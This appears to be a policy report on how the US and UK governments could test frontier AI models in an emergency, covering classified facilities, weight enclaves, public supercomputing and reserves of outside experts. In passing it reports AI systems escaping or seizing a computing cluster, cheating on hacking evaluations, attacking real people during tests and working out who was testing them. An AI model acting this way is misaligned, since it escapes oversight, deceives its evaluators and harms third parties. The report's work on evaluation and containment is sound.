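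NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, leaving roughly 80 harmless ones. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. Nearly all nuclear conversations in ordinary use are harmless, so even a much lower rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

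Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of its real traffic. The classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second system that reviews flagged conversations together correctly identified as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The partnership became uncertain on February 27, 2026, when Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, as PBS reported. A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. It is not publicly clear how the review ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has a section on chemical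 and biological tests but none on nuclear ones. That may only reflect a change in how Anthropic groups risks.

The tests could legally continue under a waiver. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but the White House allows waivers of up to a year and lists "test and evaluation arrangements" as a possible reason. The government would have to renew the waiver every year, and the tests could stop if it didn't.

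### Rooms, networks, operators and transfers

A classified facility needs a room that security officers have approved after checking its physical security, including its walls, locks, alarms and wiring. People leave their phones outside, and the computers inside are on a network with no connection to the public internet. The government doesn't have to own the computers. Amazon, for example, runs separate cloud systems for secret and top secret US government work.

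The people who run the facility also need clearances, which can take many months. They include weapons experts, system administrators, and at least one engineer who knows the model well enough to start it, because testing can't begin until it is running.

The last component is control over what enters and leaves. Staff scan incoming files for malicious code, and a reviewer must check that outgoing material contains no secrets. This review could easily become a bottleneck, because a model can write thousands of pages in an hour. Testers can reduce the amount to review by grading the answers inside the facility and sending out only scores. But developers can't work out what to fix from a score alone, which was the problem Anthropic had.

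Officials can approve the room and the network years before they know which model they will test. They can also agree in advance on what a developer may learn from a test. In the nuclear case, Anthropic received the list of warning signs only after a year of testing, a delay that would be far too long in an emergency.

### Remote access or a copy of the weights

Testers can access a model in two main ways. They can send it questions over an approved, encrypted link to the developer's servers, or the developer can move the model's weights into an isolated government computing site, called an enclave.

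The encrypted link to the developer's servers is quicker to use and leaves the weights where they are. But those servers have to decrypt each question to answer it, so they and the staff who maintain them would need approval before anyone could ask a secret question. Without that approval, testers have to use unclassified substitutes, which may be adequate for a first look at a model's biology or hacking skills but are much less useful for nuclear weapons design.

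An enclave avoids this problem, and copying the weights into it is relatively easy. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fills two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link can carry in under half an hour. Running the model takes at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and testing it on many long tasks at once takes more. Getting the developer's software to work is probably slower than copying the weights, because its engineers wrote it for a different data center and can't download missing components on an isolated network.

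| | Link to the developer's servers | Weights in a government enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Only if the developer's servers and their staff have approval | Yes, and the developer need not see them |
| Theft risk | No new copy of the weights | One more copy to protect, but few users |
| Delay | Hours, once the link exists | Days to months for each new model |
| Equipment | Secure terminals and an encrypted line | Chips, storage and engineers who can run the model |
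| How current the model is | The newest version, if the developer agrees | The last version someone moved |
| If the developer withdraws | Testing stops | Testing can continue |

Model weights may be safer from theft in an enclave than on the servers they came from, because an enclave has only a few cleared users and no public service to keep running. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, notes that it is hard to protect a model while many untrusted people are using it, and that even developing the option to secure some weights against hostile states could take years.

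An enclave's bigger weakness is that its models go out of date. In November 2024, NNSA's pilot covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June. Anthropic now replaces its models faster than that, with Fable 5.1 coming 12 weeks after Fable 5. Even unclassified government services lag. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became publicly available in July 2026 but did not reach federal customers through an approved service until August, according to Defense One. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that national security staff get models as good as those the public can use.

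Testers can partly avoid the delay by starting with an earlier version of the model. For its biological tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave experts a version from partway through development, with the safeguards removed, because expert testing took longer than automated tests. It then compared the two versions' automated test scores to check that the finished model had similar abilities. A government could likewise move an early version into the enclave and use the link to check whether the final model is much more capable.

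The link is also more vulnerable in a dispute. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the Commerce Department's own order. A local copy would have kept working, although officials would still have needed legal permission to use it.

Time matters because Trump's executive order sets a 30-day limit. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that the government can resolve everything in that period and points out that nobody knows what happens if the deadline passes. If moving a model takes three weeks, nine days remain for testing. That can be enough for a prepared team with a narrow question, since CAISI and its government partners tested Opus 4.6 for biological risks in one week.

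A government should probably have both designs, using the link for a quick first look and the enclave for secret questions and disputes. It should also move a new model into the enclave several times a year, so that it knows how long a transfer takes before it needs one urgently.

### The facilities planned in NSPM-11

Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 comes closest to a national plan for such facilities. It directed the president's science adviser and the White House budget director to produce a roadmap within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap should include high-security facilities for running advanced AI at scale and an "AI test range for national security use cases". The memorandum doesn't define the range, but the name suggests an isolated place where testers can let AI systems act without endangering real networks.

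The memorandum set a September 3 deadline for a plan but no date for opening a facility. The test range, like the rest of the memorandum, depends on funding from Congress. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for military and intelligence data centers that could resist attacks by the most capable states. About a year later, the government was still asking for a roadmap.

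There is little public evidence of progress since then. The White House does not appear to have published a roadmap by early December, though it may have finished a classified one. Meanwhile, individual agencies are building their own facilities. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has built a testing environment out of AI chips to check the models it uses for work such as directing satellites, according to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*. Engineers who know how to run models on secure machines would be useful in an emergency, but testing whether a model handles satellites well is very different from testing whether it is dangerous.

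### National laboratories and research centers as testers

The Energy Department's laboratories, which ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in 2024, are the natural place to test models for nuclear risks. For tests of hacking ability, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes other federally funded research and development centers, which are independently run organizations that work mainly for a government sponsor. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

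The proposal responds to a flaw in Trump's executive order, which lets the NSA both help set the secret standard and apply it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose qualified centers to assess models, and cleared federal officials would keep the final decision. Because their contracts restrict outside work, the centers would not depend on money from the developers they assess. The Federation accepts that another assessor adds time and expense, but considers both manageable because these centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure sites and technical staff.

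This is a good way to get capacity quickly, since the parts that take longest to set up already exist. But the centers would be less independent than they look. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a center that questioned the NSA's judgment could be contradicting part of its own sponsor. An Energy laboratory would be a better check on the NSA, but the laboratories have ties to developers. Anthropic has introduced Claude at Lawrence Livermore, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, and scientists who rely on a model every day may be slow to recommend restricting it.

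Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, as it does with CAISI's unpublished results. If NNSA's questions were too easy or its graders made errors, Anthropic and the public would probably not find out. CSET warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust between countries. A second cleared laboratory could repeat a sample of the tests. The government could also publish the model version, the dates, the number of questions and the overall verdict without revealing a weapon design.

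### Why these facilities do not measure automated AI research

A model could pass every test for nuclear risks and still be taking over its developer's research. The 2024 memorandum treats these concerns separately and gives Commerce the lead on unclassified tests for autonomy and loss of control. Test questions about AI research contain no weapons secrets. The sensitive material is the company's code and methods, which need confidentiality but not a top secret facility.

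Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 show what such work involves. In one task, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does core calculations on a chip. With an experimental set of supporting tools, it made the kernel up to 427 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold gain takes a human expert about 40 hours. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out dangerous abilities.

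Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Five at first thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could after three months of work on its tools, but none still thought so after follow-up questions. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic used internal measures of research speed, and outside testing by METR supported Anthropic's judgment that the risk was low.

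A survey of 16 employees is a weak basis for such a judgment, but a better classified facility would not have helped NNSA improve on it. NNSA would have needed experts in AI research, the company's records and enough chips to run experiments.

Secure facilities could still help in an emergency involving automated research. An isolated network is a safer place to study a model that may try to escape, as OpenAI's models did in July. A well-guarded data center could hold model weights during a halt. The planned test range could also include AI research tasks if its designers reserve enough chips for models to train other models. Most of those tasks do not need secret questions, so a government could run them sooner on unclassified computers.

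## Public computing power and the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has put more public money than the United States into a standing team of AI testers, the AI Security Institute (AISI), and has given it priority on government-funded supercomputers. AISI tests models before and after release, mostly by agreement with American companies. For several weeks in September and October 2026, it had no early access to the newest American models, although its staff and computers were still in place.

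### A testing team that began with one researcher

When Ian Hogarth became chair of what is now the AI Security Institute in June 2023, the British science department employed one AI researcher. About eleven months later the team had more than 30, by his account for the institute. This is one of the few measurements of how long any kind of standby capacity takes to activate, and Hogarth had unusually strong political backing. At that average pace, a government that started hiring on the first day of an eight-week warning would have about five researchers by the end.

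The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, several times what CAISI received in 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than AI companies. In October, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced another £120 million for the institute.

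AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, though it does not state this access as a fixed share of any machine. The computing includes the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers and small companies. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in the larger machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, and 1,024 Intel processors in Dawn at Cambridge. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records that the government announced Isambard-AI in September 2023. The machine came into full service in July 2025, so setting it up took longer than hiring the first 30 staff.

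### What AISI tests

A minister told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Its staff study how much models help with hacking and with chemical and biological weapons, how easily users can get past safeguards, and how well models can do AI research on their own. They also attack AI companies' internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses, which is similar to what evaluators inside a company do.

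In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models had cheated in every one of its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers have to read what a model did as well as its score. Results also depend on how much computing power testers let a model use on each task. With a higher limit, models solve harder problems, and the apparent speed of progress changes. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that lower-budget tests may understate the danger and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". In an emergency, a government that could afford only a small test might therefore wrongly conclude that a model was safe.

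On November 29, AISI sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter about automated AI research. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", but that it was highly uncertain how far this would go. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI's judgment reached the prime minister and the public in about a day, whereas in Washington in June a company's warning had reached the cabinet almost by accident.

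The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced Burnham's response, which consists of four principles for an international agreement and a new Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He did not restrict any model. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so the British government is still at the milder end of the possible responses.

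### Why a government might want computers it controls

A developer that runs the servers can see the testers' questions. If it then trains its next model on similar ones, even by accident, the test stops measuring anything useful. The developer may also have some control over what testers publish. At the November hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

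Running tests on a government computer doesn't automatically keep them secret from the model. In April, AISI put an open-source AI agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. But testers who control the computer can find and fix such leaks, which they can't easily do on a company's servers.

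A second reason is that a government may need to keep working during a dispute or a shutdown. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits only pay for use of those companies' models. If a company or the US government cut off access, most of the lab's AI budget would probably be unusable until the dispute ended.

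Public computers would also be useful for safety research in an emergency. In July, OpenAI's models took over one of the company's own computing clusters. After a worse incident of that kind, investigators might not trust the developer's systems and would need another place to build monitors and test safeguards.

Governments that test dangerous models themselves must also contain them. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organizations. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most testing around the end of September (AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). If an emergency had come during the pause, officials would have had to choose between waiting for the repairs and testing in an environment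 they knew was unsafe.

### What Isambard-AI could do in an emergency

To run a model, a computer first needs enough memory to hold it. Each of Isambard-AI's chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory. The trillion-parameter model from the enclave example takes up about 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored at 8 bits instead of 16, so the weights alone need at least 11 chips (1,000 ÷ 96 ≈ 10.4). Sixteen chips would leave about 500 gigabytes for the model's working memory during long tasks. Isambard-AI could run about 340 copies at once with 16 chips per copy.

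Training depends more on speed. One of these chips can do about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. In a 30-day month, or about 2.6 million seconds, the whole machine could therefore do about

5,448 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Developers rarely publish comparable figures for their latest models. Outside estimates for training the largest models of 2025 were around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training runs have kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest in late 2026 might take 2 × 10²⁷. A month of computing on Isambard-AI is about 1% of the 2025 figure and 0.3% of the late-2026 one.

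The table applies these estimates to some emergency tasks. The training figures assume six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training text, a common rule of thumb.

| Task | Assumed size | Demand on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test one copy of a trillion-parameter model | 16 chips for two weeks | 0.3% of the machine |
| Run 50 copies on long tasks | 800 chips for two weeks | 15% of the machine |
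| Train that model a little further | A billion tokens; 6 × 10²¹ operations | Under an hour |
| Train a small research model from scratch | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens; 8.4 × 10²² operations | About 11 hours |
| Retrain a leading model of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | More than seven years |
| Retrain a leading model of late 2026 | 2 × 10²⁷ operations | Nearly 30 years |

These estimates are rough, since 8-bit arithmetic could halve the training times at best and a frontier model may have several trillion parameters. But even large errors would not change what AISI could use Isambard-AI for. It could test a frontier model thoroughly, train it briefly to bring out hidden abilities, and try out safeguards on smaller models. It could also give the model AI research tasks, since the machine could train more than 60 small research models in a month. It could not retrain a frontier model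 from scratch, so if the only way to deal with a dangerous model were to build a safer one, the government would need a developer's data centers. The planned expansion of the AI Research Resource to 20 times its size by 2030 would not change this unless training runs stopped growing.

Whether public computing power is enough to repair a frontier model depends on the training required. A short round of extra training would fit easily, although it needs far more memory than testing does, roughly 170 chips' worth for a model with a trillion parameters. If the model had to practice on many long tasks, as in much current training, the repair could take thousands of times more computing power than the short round.

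Software could also cause delays. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, so engineers would have to adapt a Gemini model before it could run on Isambard-AI. They should do this before an emergency, using an older model if Google won't share a new one.

Security is probably the biggest obstacle to putting real frontier weights on the machine. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists theft, manipulation and hostile use among the risks of giving outsiders access to such models. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has said that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A copy on a university computer with many outside users would probably be even easier to steal. AISI would need a sealed-off section of the machine, or a separate machine, before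 it could ask a developer for its weights.

### The September 2026 request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September but did not give it to AISI. Its announcement limited access to "a set of U.S. organizations". On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

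The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

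A short head start for American defenders is reasonable when a model is good at finding flaws in their networks. But the policy was apparently less strict earlier in the year. In June, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a few organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). American officials may have tested those models first too, but they did not make AISI wait until after the launch.

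On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays a report that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately.

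About 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal. In the earlier example of an eight-week warning, a delay that long would leave about 16 days for testing. For most of September, AISI had over 100 technical staff and priority on a large supercomputer, but it lacked the most advanced American model and, for a separate reason, had suspended its own riskiest hacking tests.

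On September 28, AISI published results showing that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI could also test open-weight models on its own computers without anyone's permission. In July it found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. These open-weight models are useful stand-ins for developing tests. But an emergency involving automated research would probably begin with the newest model inside a company, and a substitute several months behind could easily lack the ability that caused the alarm.

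Computers and staff therefore can't replace access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. The events of September showed that even a willing company may delay access if its own government asks it to wait. A British law requiring access would help against a reluctant developer with business in Britain, but an American company could then face conflicting demands from two governments. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

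A written agreement between the two governments would be better. It could give American testers a fixed head start, perhaps a week, after which British testing would go ahead automatically. The governments should also agree that AISI keeps access to any model it is already testing if Washington cuts off other foreign users, as it did in June.

### Owning, reserving or commandeering computing power

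A government has three main ways to get computing power for an emergency. It can own machines, reserve them by contract, or order a company to put government work first.

| Method | Preparation | Time to start in an emergency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | About two years for Isambard-AI | Hours, if the right to interrupt other users is clear | Large cost up front; chips become outdated |
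| Reserve by contract | Probably months to negotiate and test | Hours to days, depending on the contract | The supplier may have ties to the developer |
| Order priority by law | A valid law and a tested procedure | Days or longer, if the company's systems are unfamiliar | Legal challenges; no trained staff or secure setup |

The British government expects to have invested at least £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. That comes to about £54,000 per chip, or roughly £1.20 an hour over five years of constant use. At that rate, a two-week test on 800 chips would cost about £330,000. Buying 800 chips solely for emergencies would cost almost £9 million a year, whether or not an emergency came.

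With a contract, the government wouldn't have to buy chips, but it would still have to pay to keep them available. If a cloud company charged £2 per chip-hour, keeping 800 chips idle all year would cost £14 million, about 26 times the price of using them for two weeks. It would be cheaper to let the supplier rent the chips to other customers and pay it a retainer to clear them within a day of a government request. A retainer of 10% of the full price, for example, would cost £1.4 million a year. The contract should also cover practice runs, because clearing 800 connected chips may take longer than the supplier promised.

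Contracts for cloud computing can create a conflict of interest, because some of the biggest cloud companies build frontier models or invest in companies that do. For example, a government testing Anthropic's model should probably not depend only on computers owned by Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic. A future US order might also stop an American supplier from serving Britain.

The United States can use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government orders for national defense and fill them ahead of other work. The government pays for what it uses, and the law protects companies from lawsuits by customers whose orders they delay. The act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, which could plausibly cover testing a model that might attack that infrastructure. Using the act to study a speedup in AI research would be easier to challenge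 in court. The act's key powers lapsed in September 2025, so a plan that depends on them needs a backup.

Even a valid order gives a government only the chips. Someone must still move the model's weights onto the machines, isolate them from other customers and get the model running. The act therefore seems most useful for expanding a test that is already working, for example from 800 chips to 8,000. In the first days of an emergency, a government needs machines that its own staff already know how to use.

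The usual objection to public ownership, that expensive chips would sit idle between emergencies while becoming outdated, is a good argument only against a computer reserved for emergencies. A shared one would have plenty of other uses. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that British start-ups applied for more than 67 million chip-hours of public computing in three months. Isambard-AI can supply fewer than 48 million in a year. Applicants no doubt ask for more than they would buy at full price, but even half the hours they requested would fill most of the machine's annual capacity.

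Standby capacity can therefore mostly be a right to interrupt other work. Researchers use the chips in ordinary times, their programs regularly save their progress, and emergency testers take over when officials ask them to. The 800-chip test would displace about 270,000 chip-hours of research, less than two of the largest grants ordinary projects can get. Officials would have to state the right to interrupt in the terms of use, because "priority access" might only mean being first in line for the next free chips. They would also have to protect medical and other urgent research from interruption.

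Safety research is an especially good use for the machines between emergencies. AISI's staff could practice on the same chips with open-weight models, and improvements to their tests would be useful even if no emergency came.

The United States could do something similar with its civilian research computers, separately from its secret facilities. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation launched a center to expand researchers' access to computing power and other resources for AI (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). The foundation set up the center for research rather than emergencies, but it could require large projects to pause when CAISI needs their chips. It could also let CAISI practice loading and running a big open-weight model a few times a year.

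## The US reserve of outside AI experts

Secure sites and supercomputers are of little use in an emergency without people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work outside government. The idea of keeping some of them on call dates back to at least 2021. That year the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, proposed a civilian reserve of technologists who would each work for the government at least 38 days a year. Bills to create a similar corps stalled in Congress.

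### The 2025 study of surge capacity

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, late 2025) examines how the US government could bring in outside AI experts within days or weeks. It draws on a review of federal hiring law and interviews with current and former officials and experts from companies, universities and nonprofits. It compares hiring routes by whom an agency can hire, how long it takes, who pays, what work the person may do and which conflict-of-interest rules apply.

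They wrote seven crisis scenarios and sorted the technical skills a response would need into eight categories. The table's last column shows how many scenarios list each kind of expertise.

| Expertise | Work in an emergency | Scenarios (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red teaming | Testing what a model can do and where it fails | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Finding out why a model misbehaves and how to control it | 6 |
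| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Tracking computing use; rolling back or shutting down a model | 4 |
| Multi-agent safety | Studying what happens when several AI systems interact | 4 |
| Adversarial defense | Protecting model weights; removing hidden backdoors | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing contaminated or secret training data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking security controls against official standards | 1 |
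| Application-layer security | Stopping users from getting past a model's safeguards | 0 |

These counts are rough. For example, in one scenario an attacker gets past a model's safeguards to design a pathogen, but the list of people needed leaves out specialists in preventing such attacks. Still, if a reserve could recruit from only one field, it should probably recruit evaluators.

None of the seven scenarios covers a dangerous speedup in AI research. Responding to one would also require people who have run large AI experiments, because they could tell from a company's logs whether its models were doing the important work. Most of these people work for frontier developers, so they also have the worst conflicts of interest.

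When the study came out, CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff, and no one in government had a full list of AI security experts with clearances. The Department of Homeland Security had hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but a number of them had already left. O'Brien and colleagues found far more expertise outside government:

- **Companies** have the widest range of skills, and the frontier developers alone employ hundreds of safety and security researchers. Many are foreign nationals, and many hold shares.
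- **Federally funded research centers**, such as RAND and MITRE, have many cleared staff and existing government contracts. They are the easiest to call on but can't supply enough people.
- **Universities** are strong in theory, and their researchers are less likely to own company shares. They are also less used to urgent work.
- **Nonprofits**, such as METR and Redwood Research, have specialized skills and expect lower pay, but they are small.
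- **Independent researchers** are flexible, but some lack the degrees that government recruiters look for.

O'Brien and colleagues call this map a best guess, partly because companies don't like to reveal what expertise they have. They made six recommendations:

1. Each agency should make an inventory of its own AI security experts, including their clearances.
2. The government should create a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts and clear and train them in advance.
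3. Agencies should add emergency clauses to their contracts and keep some experts on retainer.
4. Congress should create a special hiring power for AI emergencies or let companies lend staff to the government.
5. Agencies should speed up clearances and apply more consistent rules on past drug use.
6. Agencies should employ recruiters who can recognize AI talent.

Of these, they thought only the reserve might be enough alone. The inventory is the sensible first step, because agencies could do it within months and without a new law. It would also show which specialists the reserve most needs.

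### Hiring routes and clearance times

Agencies already have three main ways to hire outside experts without a full competition.

| Route | Who can come | Main limits | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, research centers and nonprofits | Excludes for-profit companies | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year |
| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Anyone | May not do the work of the agency's regular employees | Possibly short, but internal reviews can slow it |
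| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring | Almost anyone, under most of the exceptions | No cost sharing with the employer; some appointments are very short | Weeks or months |

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the agency and the lending organization can split the expert's salary however they like. METR could lend an evaluator this way, but Anthropic couldn't, because the law excludes even public benefit corporations. The lending organization can end the loan at any time.

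An agency can hire consultants from companies, but not to do regular employees' work. The more an agency builds up its own team of testers, the harder it becomes to justify bringing in consultants to help them. The rules also forbid using consultants to cover staff shortages, which is close to what an agency would want from them in an emergency.

Schedule A's lack of cost sharing matters little in a short emergency. The highest base salary on the main federal pay scale was about $163,000 in 2025, so 100 experts at that rate would cost roughly $2.5 million for eight weeks. The time limit on the fastest exception, for a "critical hiring need", is a more serious problem. This exception allows appointments of 30 days with one 30-day extension, up to 60 days in any 12 months. An eight-week emergency would use 56 of those days, leaving four for training. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM),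 the federal personnel agency, could avoid this limit by creating a new exception for AI emergencies, without going to Congress.

Agencies can also use contractors. Setting up a new contract usually takes several months, but under an existing one an agency can order work within weeks, or a month or two at worst. The conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees mostly don't apply to contractors' staff. That makes contracts a tempting way to bring in company researchers, but the researchers would still have the same conflicts of interest. Contractors may advise an agency but not make its decisions, and the agency must have enough expertise of its own to question their advice.

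Getting a clearance often takes longer than hiring. A secret clearance takes several months, and a top secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Some agencies grant interim clearances, which can save several months, but others allow so little work under an interim clearance that it is hardly worth having. Experts who already have a clearance may wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it. Agencies also differ in how they treat past drug use, which affects recruiting in Silicon Valley.

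Security clearances cost little compared with the harm a delay could cause. A first top secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost slightly more than $1 million. The government can start the background investigations years before it needs anyone, while the reservists keep their ordinary jobs.

### A researcher with shares in the company

Suppose a researcher at developer A holds $2 million of its shares, and officials ask her whether A's newest model is dangerous enough to halt. If a halt would cut A's value by 10%, finding the model dangerous would cost her $200,000. If she judges a model from A's rival, B, a halt might raise A's value by 3%, and the same finding would earn her $60,000. She has a reason to be lenient with A and harsh with B, even if she tries to be fair.

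Federal criminal law bars government employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer. The researcher would therefore be barred from judging A's model while she still worked there, even if she sold her shares. Shares count from the day she receives them, even if she can't sell them yet. B's model is a harder case, because a government lawyer would have to decide whether a loss for B would predictably benefit A. It often would, because there are so few frontier developers.

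O'Brien and colleagues propose making reservists "special government employees", a status for people whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. The researcher could then keep her salary from A while she served, even if the government paid her too. Regular federal employees usually can't do that. She would also face fewer limits on paid teaching and writing. The 130 days would cover two eight-week emergencies, even if she worked every weekend.

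But this status doesn't lift the criminal ban. The researcher still couldn't judge A's model and might not be allowed to judge B's. Once she left government, she could never represent A before the government in the same case. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interpret that rule so cautiously that they bar returning staff from working on the same matter at all. An agency may be able to waive some of these rules, but only case by case.

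These rules could greatly reduce the number of reservists available. If 60 of a reserve's 100 members work for frontier developers or own their shares, an emergency at one developer might leave only 40 who can assess its model. The reserve's managers should keep a list, for each developer, of the members allowed to assess its models, and update it when members change jobs or receive shares. The other 60 could still design tests in advance for others to run, or help with emergencies that don't affect their employers.

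The military already has a version of this problem in the Army Reserve's Detachment 201. The chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta joined it, and technology executives from other companies followed in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*). Ethics watchdogs wanted to know how the Army would handle the executives' potential conflicts of interest. Detachment 201 suggests that well-paid people will serve part-time, although an executive who advises generals may not have tested an AI model in years.

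### The Strategic Reserve and its draft website

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, ordered something close to the reserve that O'Brien and colleagues had recommended. It gave OPM 120 days, until October 3, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. OPM had to coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security and consult seven other senior officials and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the members as "top non-governmental experts".

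The order doesn't specify the reserve's size, who would pay for it or who could call up its members. It also doesn't explain how the government will create the reserve, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes. In *China's Sputnik moment*, Siskind (July 2026) asked whether Trump's reserve would succeed where the last one had stalled.

OPM knows the hiring rules and can change some of them, but it is an odd choice to run an emergency force because it doesn't respond to crises. O'Brien and colleagues had compared four possible hosts for a reserve: the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and NIST. Homeland Security has the most experience with emergencies, but several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join a program it sponsored. OPM may therefore be better at recruiting than Homeland Security,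 but another agency would need to take charge once the experts arrive.

On December 1, OPM briefly published a draft recruiting website for the reserve at scout.gov, then took it down. Wolfram (2026), in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, summarized the draft from screenshots that The Washington Sun had obtained:

- Members would keep their jobs and be on call for emergencies.
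- They would help federal leaders understand where advanced models are reliable and where they fail.
- They would have to be US citizens with security clearances.
- They would probably become special government employees and would never advise on matters tied to their own employers.

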